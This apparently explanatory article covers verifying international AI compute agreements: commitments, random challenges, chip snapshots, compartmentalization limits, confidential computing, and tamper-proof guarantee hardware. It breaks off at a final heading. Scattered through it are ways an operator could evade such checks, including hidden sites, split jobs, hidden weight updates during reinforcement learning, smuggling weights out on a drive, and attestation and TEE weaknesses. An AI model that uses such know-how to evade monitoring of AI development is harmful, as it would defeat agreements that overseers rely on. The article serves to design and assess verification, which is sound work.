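# Verifying claims about AI compute when the operator controls the hardware

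## Background on operators, inspectors and AI clusters

Compute verification means checking what an operator has done with AI chips that it owns and runs, when it may have reasons to lie. The usual case is an agreement between two rival states. Suppose China promises the United States that a particular data centre will only answer requests using existing AI models and will not train new ones. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists almost exactly this promise first among the claims that new tools might make provable. The United States would then have to check the promise on machines it does not own, in a building it can enter only when invited.

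The party that makes the claim is the *prover*, and the party that checks it is the *verifier*. In agreements between states, each state often has both roles. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that some agreements require each state to demonstrate its own compliance while it checks the other's. The terms also apply to a company and its regulator, a case that Shavit (2023) covers alongside the international one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit treats the prover as a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still look compliant. The verifier can deter such a prover by making detection likely enough, even if cheating remains possible.

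### Why looking is not enough

An inspector visiting an AI data centre would see mostly rows of cabinets, each of which Park Ji-eun (2026), in a Korean report for iNews24 on NVIDIA's shipments, likens to a large refrigerator. The inspector could hear that a cabinet was running and feel that it was warm, but couldn't see whether it was training a model or serving one, because the same cabinet can do both and only the code and data differ. Shavit compares the situation to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long they run and how they are configured. Inspecting AI is, if anything, harder, because enrichment leaves uranium to sample, whereas a finished computation leaves only data, which the operator can delete or rewrite.

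An inspector can't rely on a terminal's list of running jobs, because the operator's software produces that list. Some chips can sign statements about the code they run inside a trusted execution environment, but Shavit points out that a party with unlimited physical access to a chip, which the operator has, can undermine such mechanisms. According to Harack and colleagues, satellites and intelligence work can reveal another state's investments in chips and power, but give no reliable detail about its computations.

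Giving inspectors full access would settle many questions, but operators are unlikely to agree to it because the model's weights, its training data and customers' messages are what a rival would most like to steal. Naci Cankaya, who works on devices for monitoring data centres, writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the goal is for an inspector to be able to walk into a data centre in Shenzhen or Tennessee and establish cryptographically what training and inference took place there, without raising the risk of exposing weights or training data. Such an inspector has to rely on narrow questions about the machine, and which questions are worth asking depends on how the machine works.

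### What is inside a cluster

The chip that does the arithmetic is called the *accelerator* and is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). NVIDIA's current model is the Rubin GPU, which it sells in a cabinet, or *rack*, under the name Vera Rubin NVL72. Each rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs), which schedule the work and feed data to the GPUs. Park reports that more than 1,000 of these racks now ship every month. According to NVIDIA's specifications, a site that draws 100 megawatts can support about 40,000 of the GPUs.

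Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of its own *high-bandwidth memory* next to the processor, which the chip can read at 19.2 terabytes per second. (Older NVIDIA pages give 22 terabytes per second.) At 19.2, it can read the entire memory in 15 milliseconds. *Host memory*, attached to the CPUs, is larger and slower. *Disk* is slower still, and keeps its contents when the power goes off. The best disk figure comes from the previous generation. NVIDIA's reference architecture for the GB200 rack specifies four 3.84-terabyte drives for every four GPUs, or about 276 terabytes per rack.

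Separate sets of links connect these parts. Inside a rack, NVLink joins the 72 GPUs so tightly that software can treat them as one large accelerator. The *backend network* connects the racks to each other. For the earlier racks, NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes it as a separate fabric for traffic between GPUs. The *frontend network* carries requests and answers in and out of the cluster, and it usually shares the rack's ports with storage and management traffic. Network engineers also call the backend "east-west" and the frontend "north-south". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a design for recording what enters and leaves a cluster, uses both pairs of names.

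The table gives rough figures for one rack. The network rows are based on the port counts in NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72*. Link speeds are totals for both directions. The last column gives the calculated time one GPU would need to receive 288 gigabytes, enough to fill its memory, over its equal share of each link at full rated speed.

| Part | Size or speed per rack | Time to bring 288 GB to one GPU |
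|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 20.7 TB | 0.015 s (already there, time to read) |
| Host memory | up to 54 TB | 0.3 s or more |
| Disk (GB200 rack) | about 276 TB | several seconds |
| NVLink, within the rack | 216 TB/s | 0.2 s |
| Backend ports, between racks | 28.8 TB/s | 1.4 s |
| Frontend ports | 3.6 TB/s | 11.5 s |

A chip can reach data in its own memory nearly a hundred times faster than the same data in another rack. Checks that work under a deadline depend on this gap. Link bandwidth also falls sharply from the chip outward, in a ratio of 60 to 8 to 1, and the cables that leave the building may well carry less than the racks' frontend ports combined. A verifier can record traffic much more easily at the outer edge, but most traffic between GPUs never gets there.

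### Training and inference

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. *Training* sets the weights. The chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure the error in its output, compute the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce that error (the gradient), and adjust the weights accordingly. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. *Inference* uses the weights without changing them. The model receives a request and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

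Training and inference load the machine differently. Serving a model with a trillion weights at one byte per weight takes about a terabyte of memory, which fits on four Rubin GPUs. A common training method needs something like 16 bytes per weight, because the chips also store gradients and running averages of past gradients. That comes to 16 terabytes, or most of a rack's memory. Training also takes more arithmetic, by the usual rule of thumb about six operations per weight for each token, compared with two for inference. No single chip can hold a large model, so each holds a slice, and the chips must keep combining their gradients, which sends regular bursts of traffic across the backend network.

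Inference tends to be limited first by memory speed, and *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) makes this point about generating text from long contexts. Suppose a GPU holds 192 gigabytes of weights, one byte each, and needs all of them for every token. Reading them takes 10 milliseconds, while the multiplications and additions take about 0.02 milliseconds at the chip's rated 17.5 million billion operations per second. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time, so operators batch hundreds of requests together and read the weights once for all of them. The GPU must also store intermediate results for every open conversation, called the *KV cache*, and with long conversations these spill over from high-bandwidth memory into host memory and flash storage. A cluster running only the inference its operator declares therefore has full memory and some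 unused arithmetic capacity, which makes it harder for a verifier to rule out a second job.

Despite their many differences, training and inference are hard to tell apart reliably from traffic alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates traffic within a server as a doubtful signal, because both jobs split their work across neighbouring chips. Many current models place specialised sub-networks, called experts, on different GPUs, and NVIDIA's engineers describe sudden bursts of all-to-all traffic during both training and inference of such models. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder still, since the model spends much of the run producing answers, which is inference, before the weights change. Size would be a better clue, as large training runs occupy thousands of chips for many days. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements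 About AI Development* considers this unlikely to work between states, because the state is in effect the only customer and can split one large job into many small ones that look innocent.

### Commitments, challenges and protocols

If observation won't work, the prover has to make a claim specific enough that it could be false. Cryptography has good tools for binding a party to its claims.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. With the common function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A prover can therefore hand over the hash of today's activity log, keep the log itself private, and reveal it next month. If even one character of the log has changed, its hash will not match the one handed over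 earlier. This is called a *hash commitment*, and with SHA-256 it takes only 32 bytes, even for the contents of a GPU's whole memory.

Commitments have two limits. If the hidden data is easy to guess, such as a "yes" or "no", the verifier can hash both words and see which one matches, so the prover should mix in a secret random string before hashing. More importantly, a commitment fixes what the prover said but doesn't show that it was true. A prover that commits to a false log can't change it later, but that is useful only if somebody checks the log.

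Checking everything is usually impractical, so a verifier can instead use a *random challenge*, which checks a part chosen at random. Suppose a prover claims to have a thousand-page book. The verifier names a page at random and asks for its full text. A prover with only half the pages can answer about half the time, so it will pass ten such challenges roughly once in a thousand tries, and the verifier has to read only ten pages. The prover must not be able to predict which pages will be chosen, because it would then need to keep only those ten.

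A *prover-verifier protocol* puts such moves in a fixed order, so that an honest prover always passes and a dishonest one probably fails. For example, the prover hashes each page of a thousand-page log separately and gives the verifier the thousand hashes. After receiving them, the verifier picks page 417. The prover produces the page, and the verifier hashes it, compares the result with the committed hash, and checks whether the events recorded on the page really happened. If the verifier picked before the prover committed, the prover could write one honest page and invent the other 999.

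Shavit's 2023 proposal for checking training runs would use firmware on every chip to interrupt it at random moments, copy the slice of weights then in memory, and store a hash of that slice. If the moments were predictable, the prover could swap in harmless weights just before each one. The prover would also keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Later the verifier would choose chips at random, inspect them physically for tampering, and read off the hashes. For each hash, the prover would have to supply a transcript that could have produced those weights.

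The number of chips the verifier must inspect depends on *q*, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of a forbidden run. This equals the share of the prover's chips that took part, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot. If the verifier inspects *s* chips, the probability that none of them holds evidence is about (1 − *q*)^*s*. Suppose a prover has 100,000 H100s, the leading NVIDIA chip of that time, and a run goes 10^25 operations past its permitted limit within 30 days. At the speed Shavit assumes, the extra work occupies about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 percent. If each of these chips saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in the month. So *q* is about 3.6 percent, and a little over 60 inspections a month have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one chip with evidence. Shavit's own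 figure for a run of this size is 771 inspections a year. For ten million faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

The statistics are probably the strongest part of that design, and the chips are more of a problem. The scheme needs security features that many chips already sold lack, firmware that keeps accurate logs, and inspections that can detect physical tampering. Shavit also recognized that confirming a transcript by re-running the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, and left finding a more efficient method to further research.

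### Origins of the field

The model for verifying claims about AI compute comes from arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 relied on the IAEA to check that civilian nuclear programmes stayed civilian. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Under the later START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random. Amodo dates the field of AI verification to 2020, when researchers from companies, universities and think tanks called for using computer security and cryptography to verify claims about AI development. Shavit's design followed in 2023, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still listed the verification of compute workloads as unsolved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,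 2025) divided the task into four subgoals and focused largely on devices outside the chip, such as network taps and power sensors, which might be added to hardware not designed for inspection. According to Cankaya, about 40 people at a workshop in Berkeley largely agreed on the same approach. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Amodo is now building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, but the tools are not ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean switching data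 centres off, with inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stay off.

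## What an operator claims, and when a claim can be checked

A promise to switch off a data centre is the easiest to check, but keeping it probably costs the operator the most. Operators will prefer a narrower promise that leaves the machines running, such as not training new models. To check that, a verifier has to know far more about what the chips are doing, and some promises that sound precise have no obvious test.

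### Four subgoals

The IAEA checks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues start from that division and arrive at four subgoals for AI. The prover first declares, confidentially, which large clusters it owns and what it ran on them. The verifier then has to establish that:

- 1A: the prover did the declared work, and did it as declared
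- 1B: the declared work complies with the rules
- 2A: the declared clusters did no other large-scale work
- 2B: the prover has no other large clusters

"Large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, which excludes small clusters and consumer hardware. If all four statements are true, the prover complied.

A claim can pass some of these and fail another. Suppose an operator declares one site with 40,000 GPUs and hands over records of the answers that an approved chat model gave there in March. The verifier recomputes a sample of the answers and they match, so the declaration passes 1A. The model passed the required safety tests, which satisfies 1B. But the answers account for the work of only 30,000 GPUs, and the other 10,000 spent the month training a successor. The operator has broken its promise and fails 2A, even though every record is true. If it had trained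 the successor in an undeclared warehouse, the verifier would have found nothing wrong at the declared site, and only a search for hidden clusters (2B) could have exposed the training. An operator can also fail when it declares everything truthfully. Baker and colleagues give the case of a prover that openly declares training data containing prohibited biological sequences and hopes the verifier won't notice, which violates only 1B.

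Baker and colleagues judge a verification regime by its weakest subgoal. If the verifier would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden site only three times in ten, a prover that wants to cheat will build the hidden site, so the regime's detection rate is three in ten. A prover might also split a forbidden job between declared machines and a hidden site so that neither part counts as large-scale. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal at, say, half the overall one.

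Devices attached to chips and cables do little for 2B, since the verifier has to find a site before attaching anything there. Sites may also get harder to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) considers developers who spread a frontier-scale run over scattered hardware to escape the registration and monitoring that a large data centre would attract.

Subgoal 1B is hard for a different reason. AI models' capabilities still outpace evaluators' ability to test them, according to the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Even a perfectly secure test may therefore fail to measure what the rule covers. 1B also depends on 1A, because a prover could submit a weaker model for testing than the one it deploys. That leaves 1A and 2A as the subgoals where engineering on the machines themselves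 can help most.

### Five claims in order of difficulty

Some claims an operator might make need much more of this machinery than others. The table lists five, roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Claim | What the verifier has to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are idle | The declared machines are off | Finding undeclared machines |
| Inference only | No large job on these machines was training | Defining inference, and ruling out a second job |
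| Approved models only | All outputs came from listed weights | Identifying weights without seeing them |
| Training below a compute limit | Every operation that went into a model, at every site | Counting over months, including work done earlier |
| A stated share of compute for a purpose | The total, and what each job was for | The purpose is not visible in the computation |

An idle chip draws little power and gives off little heat, so inspectors with meters and cameras could confirm that it is off without learning anything secret. A cap on how many chips a party owns is also easy to check. It doesn't cover how the chips are used, so Baker and colleagues need only 2B to check it.

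The claims "inference only" and "approved models only" are similarly hard to verify, and which is harder depends on the method. The second reveals more, because it identifies the weights. But it is also more precise, which can make it easier to test. A verifier that can match outputs to a list of approved models may never need to decide what counts as inference.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) supports part of this ordering in a setting where the cloud company is a third party with no stake in the answer. It found that cloud companies can use data they already hold to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to count the compute a customer consumed. They mostly can't establish which model the customer ran, or on what data, without looking at confidential code or data. When the prover runs the cloud itself, even the compute count and the evidence that separates training from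 inference come from the prover.

Counting a customer's chip-hours is also much easier than counting the compute behind one model. Governance frameworks increasingly use cumulative training compute to decide which models count as high-impact, but Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that enforcement still relies on developers' own reports. A run can pause, move to another site and resume from saved weights, so the verifier has to trace the model's whole history. The count can also miss compute used to produce training data. If a very large model writes the text that a small one trains on, the small model's own run may stay well under the limit while depending on far more computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for attaching secure processors to AI chips, lists this as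 an open problem.

A claim about purpose seems to me beyond what measurements of chips can settle.

The same computation can test a model for hacking skills or help improve them, and only people and documents can show which the operator intended. This is a problem for any scheme in which companies disclose how they divide their compute. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya similarly expects coarse totals, such as a model's training compute or the split between training and inference, to reveal too little about covert development.

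### Positive and negative claims

Some of these differences come from the logic of the claim. A positive claim asserts that particular work happened, and the prover can produce the evidence for it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that a company must run the model it claims to run and not a cheaper one. To check compliance, the verifier needs only 1A and doesn't need to know what else the company's machines did that day.

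The prover can't produce evidence of a training run that never happened, so to support a negative claim it has to account for the time and capacity in which one could have happened. This means proving a very large positive claim, roughly that the listed work is everything the chips did and that it fills their capacity. The list must include non-AI work, because data-centre GPUs can run other kinds of program too. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such jobs to other chips or developing separate checks for them.

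Small gaps in the operator's account matter because the clusters are so large. At a 40,000-GPU site, 1 percent of unexplained capacity is 400 GPUs. If these were Rubin GPUs running at 40 percent of their rated speed, they could perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in a month, not far below the 10^25 operations of excess training in Shavit's example.

Baker and colleagues note that a verifier checking compliance with a rule against certain kinds of training need not confirm every answer the operator claims to have given users, if it can bound the compute used for development in another way. One way would be to lock some chips into small fixed groups that are impractical for training.

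### What "inference only" means

A cluster could run only inference, leaving every weight unchanged, and still do most of the work of building a better model. It could produce training data for another model or test candidate versions sent from elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that, in reinforcement learning, a cluster could generate and score a model's attempts at tasks while another site updates the weights.

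The promise has at least two readings. The narrower one is that no weights change on these machines, which a verifier might be able to check at the cluster. The broader one is that nothing on these machines contributes to a new model, which depends on where the outputs go after they leave the building. If an agreement means the broader promise but checks only the narrower one, the operator could break it without being detected.

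Even if the parties settle on the narrower reading, no tool can report correctly for every program whether it is training. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program outputs a trained model. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q, discards the result, and then trains a small model and outputs it. The new program outputs a trained model if and only if Q finishes, so we could use the tool to determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such tool can exist.

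The theorem is less of an obstacle than it may sound, because real jobs run for a limited time and a verifier could tolerate some false alarms or accept only programs in a restricted form, such as a computation graph of limited depth in which every operation is visible. The practical problems are worse. A prover can disguise its code, the tool would have to recognise training methods that nobody has invented yet, and an outsider who reads the code learns the operator's algorithmic secrets. Two proposals avoid classifying arbitrary programs.

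### Lists of approved weights and code

Plan A, a proposal for overseeing AI compute by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes approved lists. The parties agree on which model weights and inference programs a cluster may run, and experts examine each program once, before it joins the list. After that, the verifier only has to establish whether the cluster ran something on the list, which has a definite answer, instead of judging whether a computation is training. It does this by comparing hashes and by replay, which means running a declared computation again to see whether it gives the recorded output.

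A list would fit naturally with a rule that AI systems need approval before deployment, which is one of the sample rules in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The drawbacks are bureaucracy, because every new model and every change to the serving code needs approval, and some exposure of secrets, because somebody has to see the code to approve it.

Lists also partly solve the reinforcement learning problem. A developer that updates weights at a hidden site can't load the new version onto the monitored machines, because that version isn't on the list. The monitored machines can only keep running the old model, whose attempts should become less useful as the hidden model improves. However, a list doesn't stop the monitored machines from producing training data.

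### Compartmentalization

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Reuter and colleagues (2026) instead look for a property that inference naturally has and frontier training can't have, whatever the program's code looks like.

The definition starts from a frozen package of weights and inference code, to which the prover commits in advance, and three limits, which can be written *a*, *b* and *c*. A workload is compartmentalized if its traffic splits into pairs of inputs and outputs, (*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂) and so on, such that:

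- each input *x* is smaller than *a*
- each output *y* is smaller than *b*
- the computation that turns each *x* into its *y* uses at most *c* operations

Each piece must start again from the frozen package. Anything it needs from an earlier piece must be passed in through *x*, where it counts against the limit.

Ordinary inference fits comfortably. A very long conversation of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, and the frozen package plus those 2 megabytes are enough to reproduce the answer. A training run on a trillion tokens, treated as a single piece, needs a million times as much input. It also needs about three million times as much arithmetic, since training takes roughly three times as many operations per token. Modern models use 30 to 100 times more text than that in their main training.

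The prover could try cutting the run into small steps, each with no more text than a conversation. But each step needs the weights and the running averages that training keeps, as the previous step left them, and the frozen package contains neither. For a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, this training state is roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the 2-megabyte input. Recomputing the state from the beginning at every step would avoid storing it, but would break the limits on input and compute. Compression would help, but it would have to shrink the state by a factor of millions.

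A verifier can check these limits without reading the program. It needs commitments to the traffic and a way to have randomly chosen pieces rerun within the limits. The rerunning can happen on the prover's own hardware, so weights and messages do not have to leave it. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass such checks while running frontier training, even with algorithms designed for the purpose.

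Their argument concerns frontier training and is weaker for smaller jobs. Some fine-tuning methods adjust only a few million parameters. At 16 bytes each, two million parameters need 32 megabytes of training state, which is close to what a legitimate request might contain. Requests with images are larger still. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for limiting cluster traffic, allows 50 to 150 bytes per token for image-heavy work. At the upper figure, a million tokens take 150 megabytes, and Kimi K3's training state is around 100,000 times larger than that, a ratio that is still large but down from millions.

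This definition limits data and compute, so an operator cannot evade it by calling training-like work "inference". A harder problem would arise if models really began to learn from their users during inference. Suppose a future assistant kept 100 gigabytes of learned state for each customer and loaded it with every request. The input limit would have to rise to at least 100 gigabytes. The state of a large training run is only 100 to 200 times larger, and compression might then close the gap. The parties would have to forbid such assistants on monitored clusters or accept a weaker check.

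### How strict a check needs to be

No check will stop hidden training completely, and beyond a certain point stricter checks help little, because some chips will go unmonitored anyway. Plan A estimates that an agreement might keep the unmonitored share of the world's AI compute as low as 0.1 percent. If monitored chips can train at only a thousandth of their normal speed, together they contribute about as much to hidden training as the unmonitored chips do.

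Let *u* be the unmonitored share of compute and *S* the factor by which the checks slow training on monitored chips. A cheater that could use all of this compute would keep *u* + (1 − *u*)/*S* of the original training capacity. If *u* is 0.1 percent, a 100-fold slowdown leaves 1.1 percent of that capacity and a 1,000-fold slowdown leaves 0.2 percent. Perfect checks would still leave 0.1 percent. At the 40,000-GPU site, a 1,000-fold slowdown is equivalent to leaving 40 GPUs free to train.

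The 0.1 percent is the optimistic end of Plan A's 80 percent confidence interval. If 1 percent of compute escapes, a 100-fold slowdown brings the total down to 2 percent, and even perfect checks could only bring it down to 1 percent. A thousandfold slowdown is therefore close to the most that is worth requiring, and a less demanding check may do nearly as well.

Lucid Computing estimates that its design would slow the training of a model ten times the size of today's largest by a factor of at least 350, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000. In the same formula, a factor of 350 leaves about 0.4 percent. These figures deserve little weight for now, because the company is assessing its own unbuilt design and took the numbers from an AI-generated analysis. The company also concedes that the guarantee is weaker for models smaller than the current frontier.

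The formula itself is flawed because it treats monitored and unmonitored chips as working separately. In reinforcement learning, monitored chips can generate attempts at full speed while a few hidden chips update the model, so slowing training on the monitored chips 1,000-fold could slow the whole project by much less.

Any fixed slowdown also matters less as training methods improve. A cheater left with 0.2 percent of the original capacity is slowed 500-fold. If better methods cut the compute needed for training by a factor of three every year, they would make up for that slowdown in under six years. With a factor of ten, they would do so in under three. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the newest capabilities, so that defenders can understand and use them before they spread.

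## What the verifier can and cannot assume

Any estimate of how much a check would slow a cheater depends on assumptions about the machines and the building. For example, a verifier might record all the traffic on the cables it knows about but miss data that leaves on another cable. The table lists assumptions a design can make, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Assumption | What fails if it is false |
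|---|---|
| Light in fibre has a known top speed | A distant machine could answer in place of a nearby one |
| Nobody can break standard hashes and signatures | The prover could change a record after committing to it |
| The list of chips and their specifications is right | Spare capacity could do undeclared work |
| Nothing leaves the premises except by known routes | Results could leave without any record |
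| A party's own devices work as designed | The verifier could accept forged records, or the prover could leak secrets |
| The other side's devices work as designed | The other side could decide the result of the check |

The verifier can rely on the speed of light because no engineering can get around it. A kilometre of ordinary fibre delays a signal by about 5 microseconds, so a machine 10 kilometres away takes at least 100 microseconds longer than one in the room to receive a question and return an answer. Light travels almost 50 percent faster in some newer fibres with hollow cores, so a careful verifier would calculate the delay using the speed of light in a vacuum. The verifier can also copy data with a passive optical splitter, which has no electronics in which to hide a program.

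The verifier can also fairly safely assume that standard cryptography is secure. If somebody found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, the prover could commit to one and later show the other. Using two unrelated hash functions together would be a simple precaution.

A verifier cannot treat published chip specifications as exact. NVIDIA has published two figures for the Rubin GPU's memory speed that differ by about 15 percent, and a verifier that relied on the lower one could overlook that much spare capacity. The list also does not cover undeclared data centres.

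The most important assumption is probably that the premises are guarded. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a single drive that a technician could carry out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes that its recording device sits on the only route out, and leaves the guarding to others. Cameras, guards and surprise inspections would help, but an attacker can rehearse in private on a copy of the equipment and use only the methods that worked.

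Hardware is *mutually trusted* if both parties believe it behaves as specified, and *unilaterally trusted* if only one does. A mutually trusted chip inside every AI server would make verification far simpler, and chipmakers already sell something similar.

### Confidential computing on current chips

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the program's memory with keys that the owner's software never holds, and detects tampering with that memory. The hardware also produces an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software it loaded. To do this, it hashes the software at launch and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A remote party sends its data only after checking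 the signatures and confirming that the hash matches that of a program it has already examined.

In a compute agreement, the program could be an approved inference server. The attestation would show that a genuine chip had loaded exactly that server, which is much of what a verifier needs to check compliance with a list of approved code. It would not show what neighboring chips were doing.

Until recently, large models were a poor fit for confidential computing. On NVIDIA's H100, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVLink traffic between GPUs had no protection, so a confidential job had to send that traffic through the host computer. In April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* still described multi-GPU support as something NVIDIA had suggested for its next generation. Asad and Grunseid have since run models on eight B200 GPUs with encrypted links, losing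 only 1 to 3 percent of inference throughput with well-configured software. Training lost 10 to 13 percent, all of it to encrypted communication between the GPUs. NVIDIA describes protection that extends across all 72 GPUs in its current Vera Rubin racks, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch — again* names Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting it.

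In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested groups of B300 GPUs for Phala, a company that sells confidential computing. A customer could verify its own GPUs, but not the software that configures the links between them or the routing tables that direct their traffic. The host controls both, and under an agreement the host is the prover. Neither team measured links between servers, although a site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs would have more than 550 racks to connect. Asad and Grunseid describe these GPUs' memory as encrypted, while Yin and Wang conclude that the data is unencrypted and a firewall controls access to it. A firewall blocks other software, but it may not stop someone with laboratory equipment from reading the memory.

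The operator of an AI cluster could have that equipment and keep the chip for years. Vendors don't guarantee that commercial TEEs will withstand such an owner. After researchers attacked Intel's TEEs by attaching hardware to a server's memory, Intel (2025) repeated that it considers such physical attacks out of scope.

Attestation also does not establish where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a genuine machine and then sent its data to a different one. A valid attestation does not mean that the software is safe, either. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) describes break-ins at two companies that use TEEs to keep customers' prompts private. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode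 that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI the hardware protection worked, but the attackers exploited a flaw in the software inside the protected area. Miller could identify only one professional audit of the software these companies use.

### FlexHEG and tamper-proof enclosures

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposal for hardware that would resist tampering even by a state that physically possesses the chip. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the *guarantee processor*. All data entering or leaving the enclosure would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls the component on the data path an *interlock*. Because the guarantee processors would also set up the encrypted connections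 between chips, they could identify which chips were working together.

This would allow much broader claims than a TEE does. Guarantee processors across a cluster could add up their counts and sign a statement that a model took less than 10^25 operations to train, without revealing the exact number. They could also sign statements about a chip's approximate location or the results of a safety test, and they could enforce a limit on a training run by halting the run when it reaches that limit. If anyone opened an enclosure, sensors would cause the device to erase its secrets, including the key that signs the statements. The device could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

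FlexHEG is still mostly a design. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype the same month. However, the paper found no active projects and concluded that progress had stalled. It estimates that wide deployment of a fully tamper-proof version would take 6 to 12 years from early 2026, even with generous funding and help from chipmakers. A version that only reveals tampering, fitted to existing servers and combined with inspections, might take 3 to 8 years. At least one start-up, Tamper Sec, is developing add-on physical protection for existing servers.

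*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that those most needed for treaties were the least mature. Ansari warns that the guarantee processor would be a single point of failure, and notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic went through one. For a Rubin GPU, that traffic would include everything it exchanges over NVLink with the other 71 GPUs in its rack. The B200 results suggest that fast links can be encrypted with an acceptable loss of performance, but inspecting the traffic as well may be much harder.

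### Why rivals might not trust the same chip

Suppose China wants to check an American data centre full of NVIDIA chips. Every attestation would depend on keys that an American company had certified, and China would have to believe that the US government couldn't make the company certify a false key. The United States would have the same problem with Chinese-made chips in China. A prover using the verifier's chips would instead worry that the chips were sending the verifier more information than the agreement allowed.

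FlexHEG's designers try to avoid dependence on one vendor by making the design open source and letting all parties monitor the supply chain. For enforcement, they suggest that a chip might stop working unless it installed a firmware update about every three months. But whoever could withhold the update could shut down a rival's clusters, so the parties would have to agree on who controls it.

Publishing a design also doesn't show that the factory built it. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed ways to protect chips from design through fabrication and found none sufficient by itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* draws on their survey for examples of what could go wrong. A supplier could hide something in a circuit block it sells to the chip's designers, or someone could swap one piece of silicon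 for another during packaging. A factory could even change the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, without altering the visible layout, and no software update could remove that change.

A malicious circuit can also be tiny. Ansari cites a design for a licence-checking security block that uses fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so a hidden circuit of that size would use less than one two-millionth of the chip's transistors.

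*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors could examine chip designs and then test randomly selected chips against them. If 1 percent of chips carried a hidden circuit and the testing laboratory always recognised it, testing 300 chips would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the laboratory recognised it only once in a hundred times, the same confidence would take about 30,000 tests. Nobody knows how often a laboratory would recognise a circuit designed to escape detection, and no accepted method exists for proving that a complex chip contains nothing hidden. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent about three decades working on electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

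### What supporters of hardware trust reply

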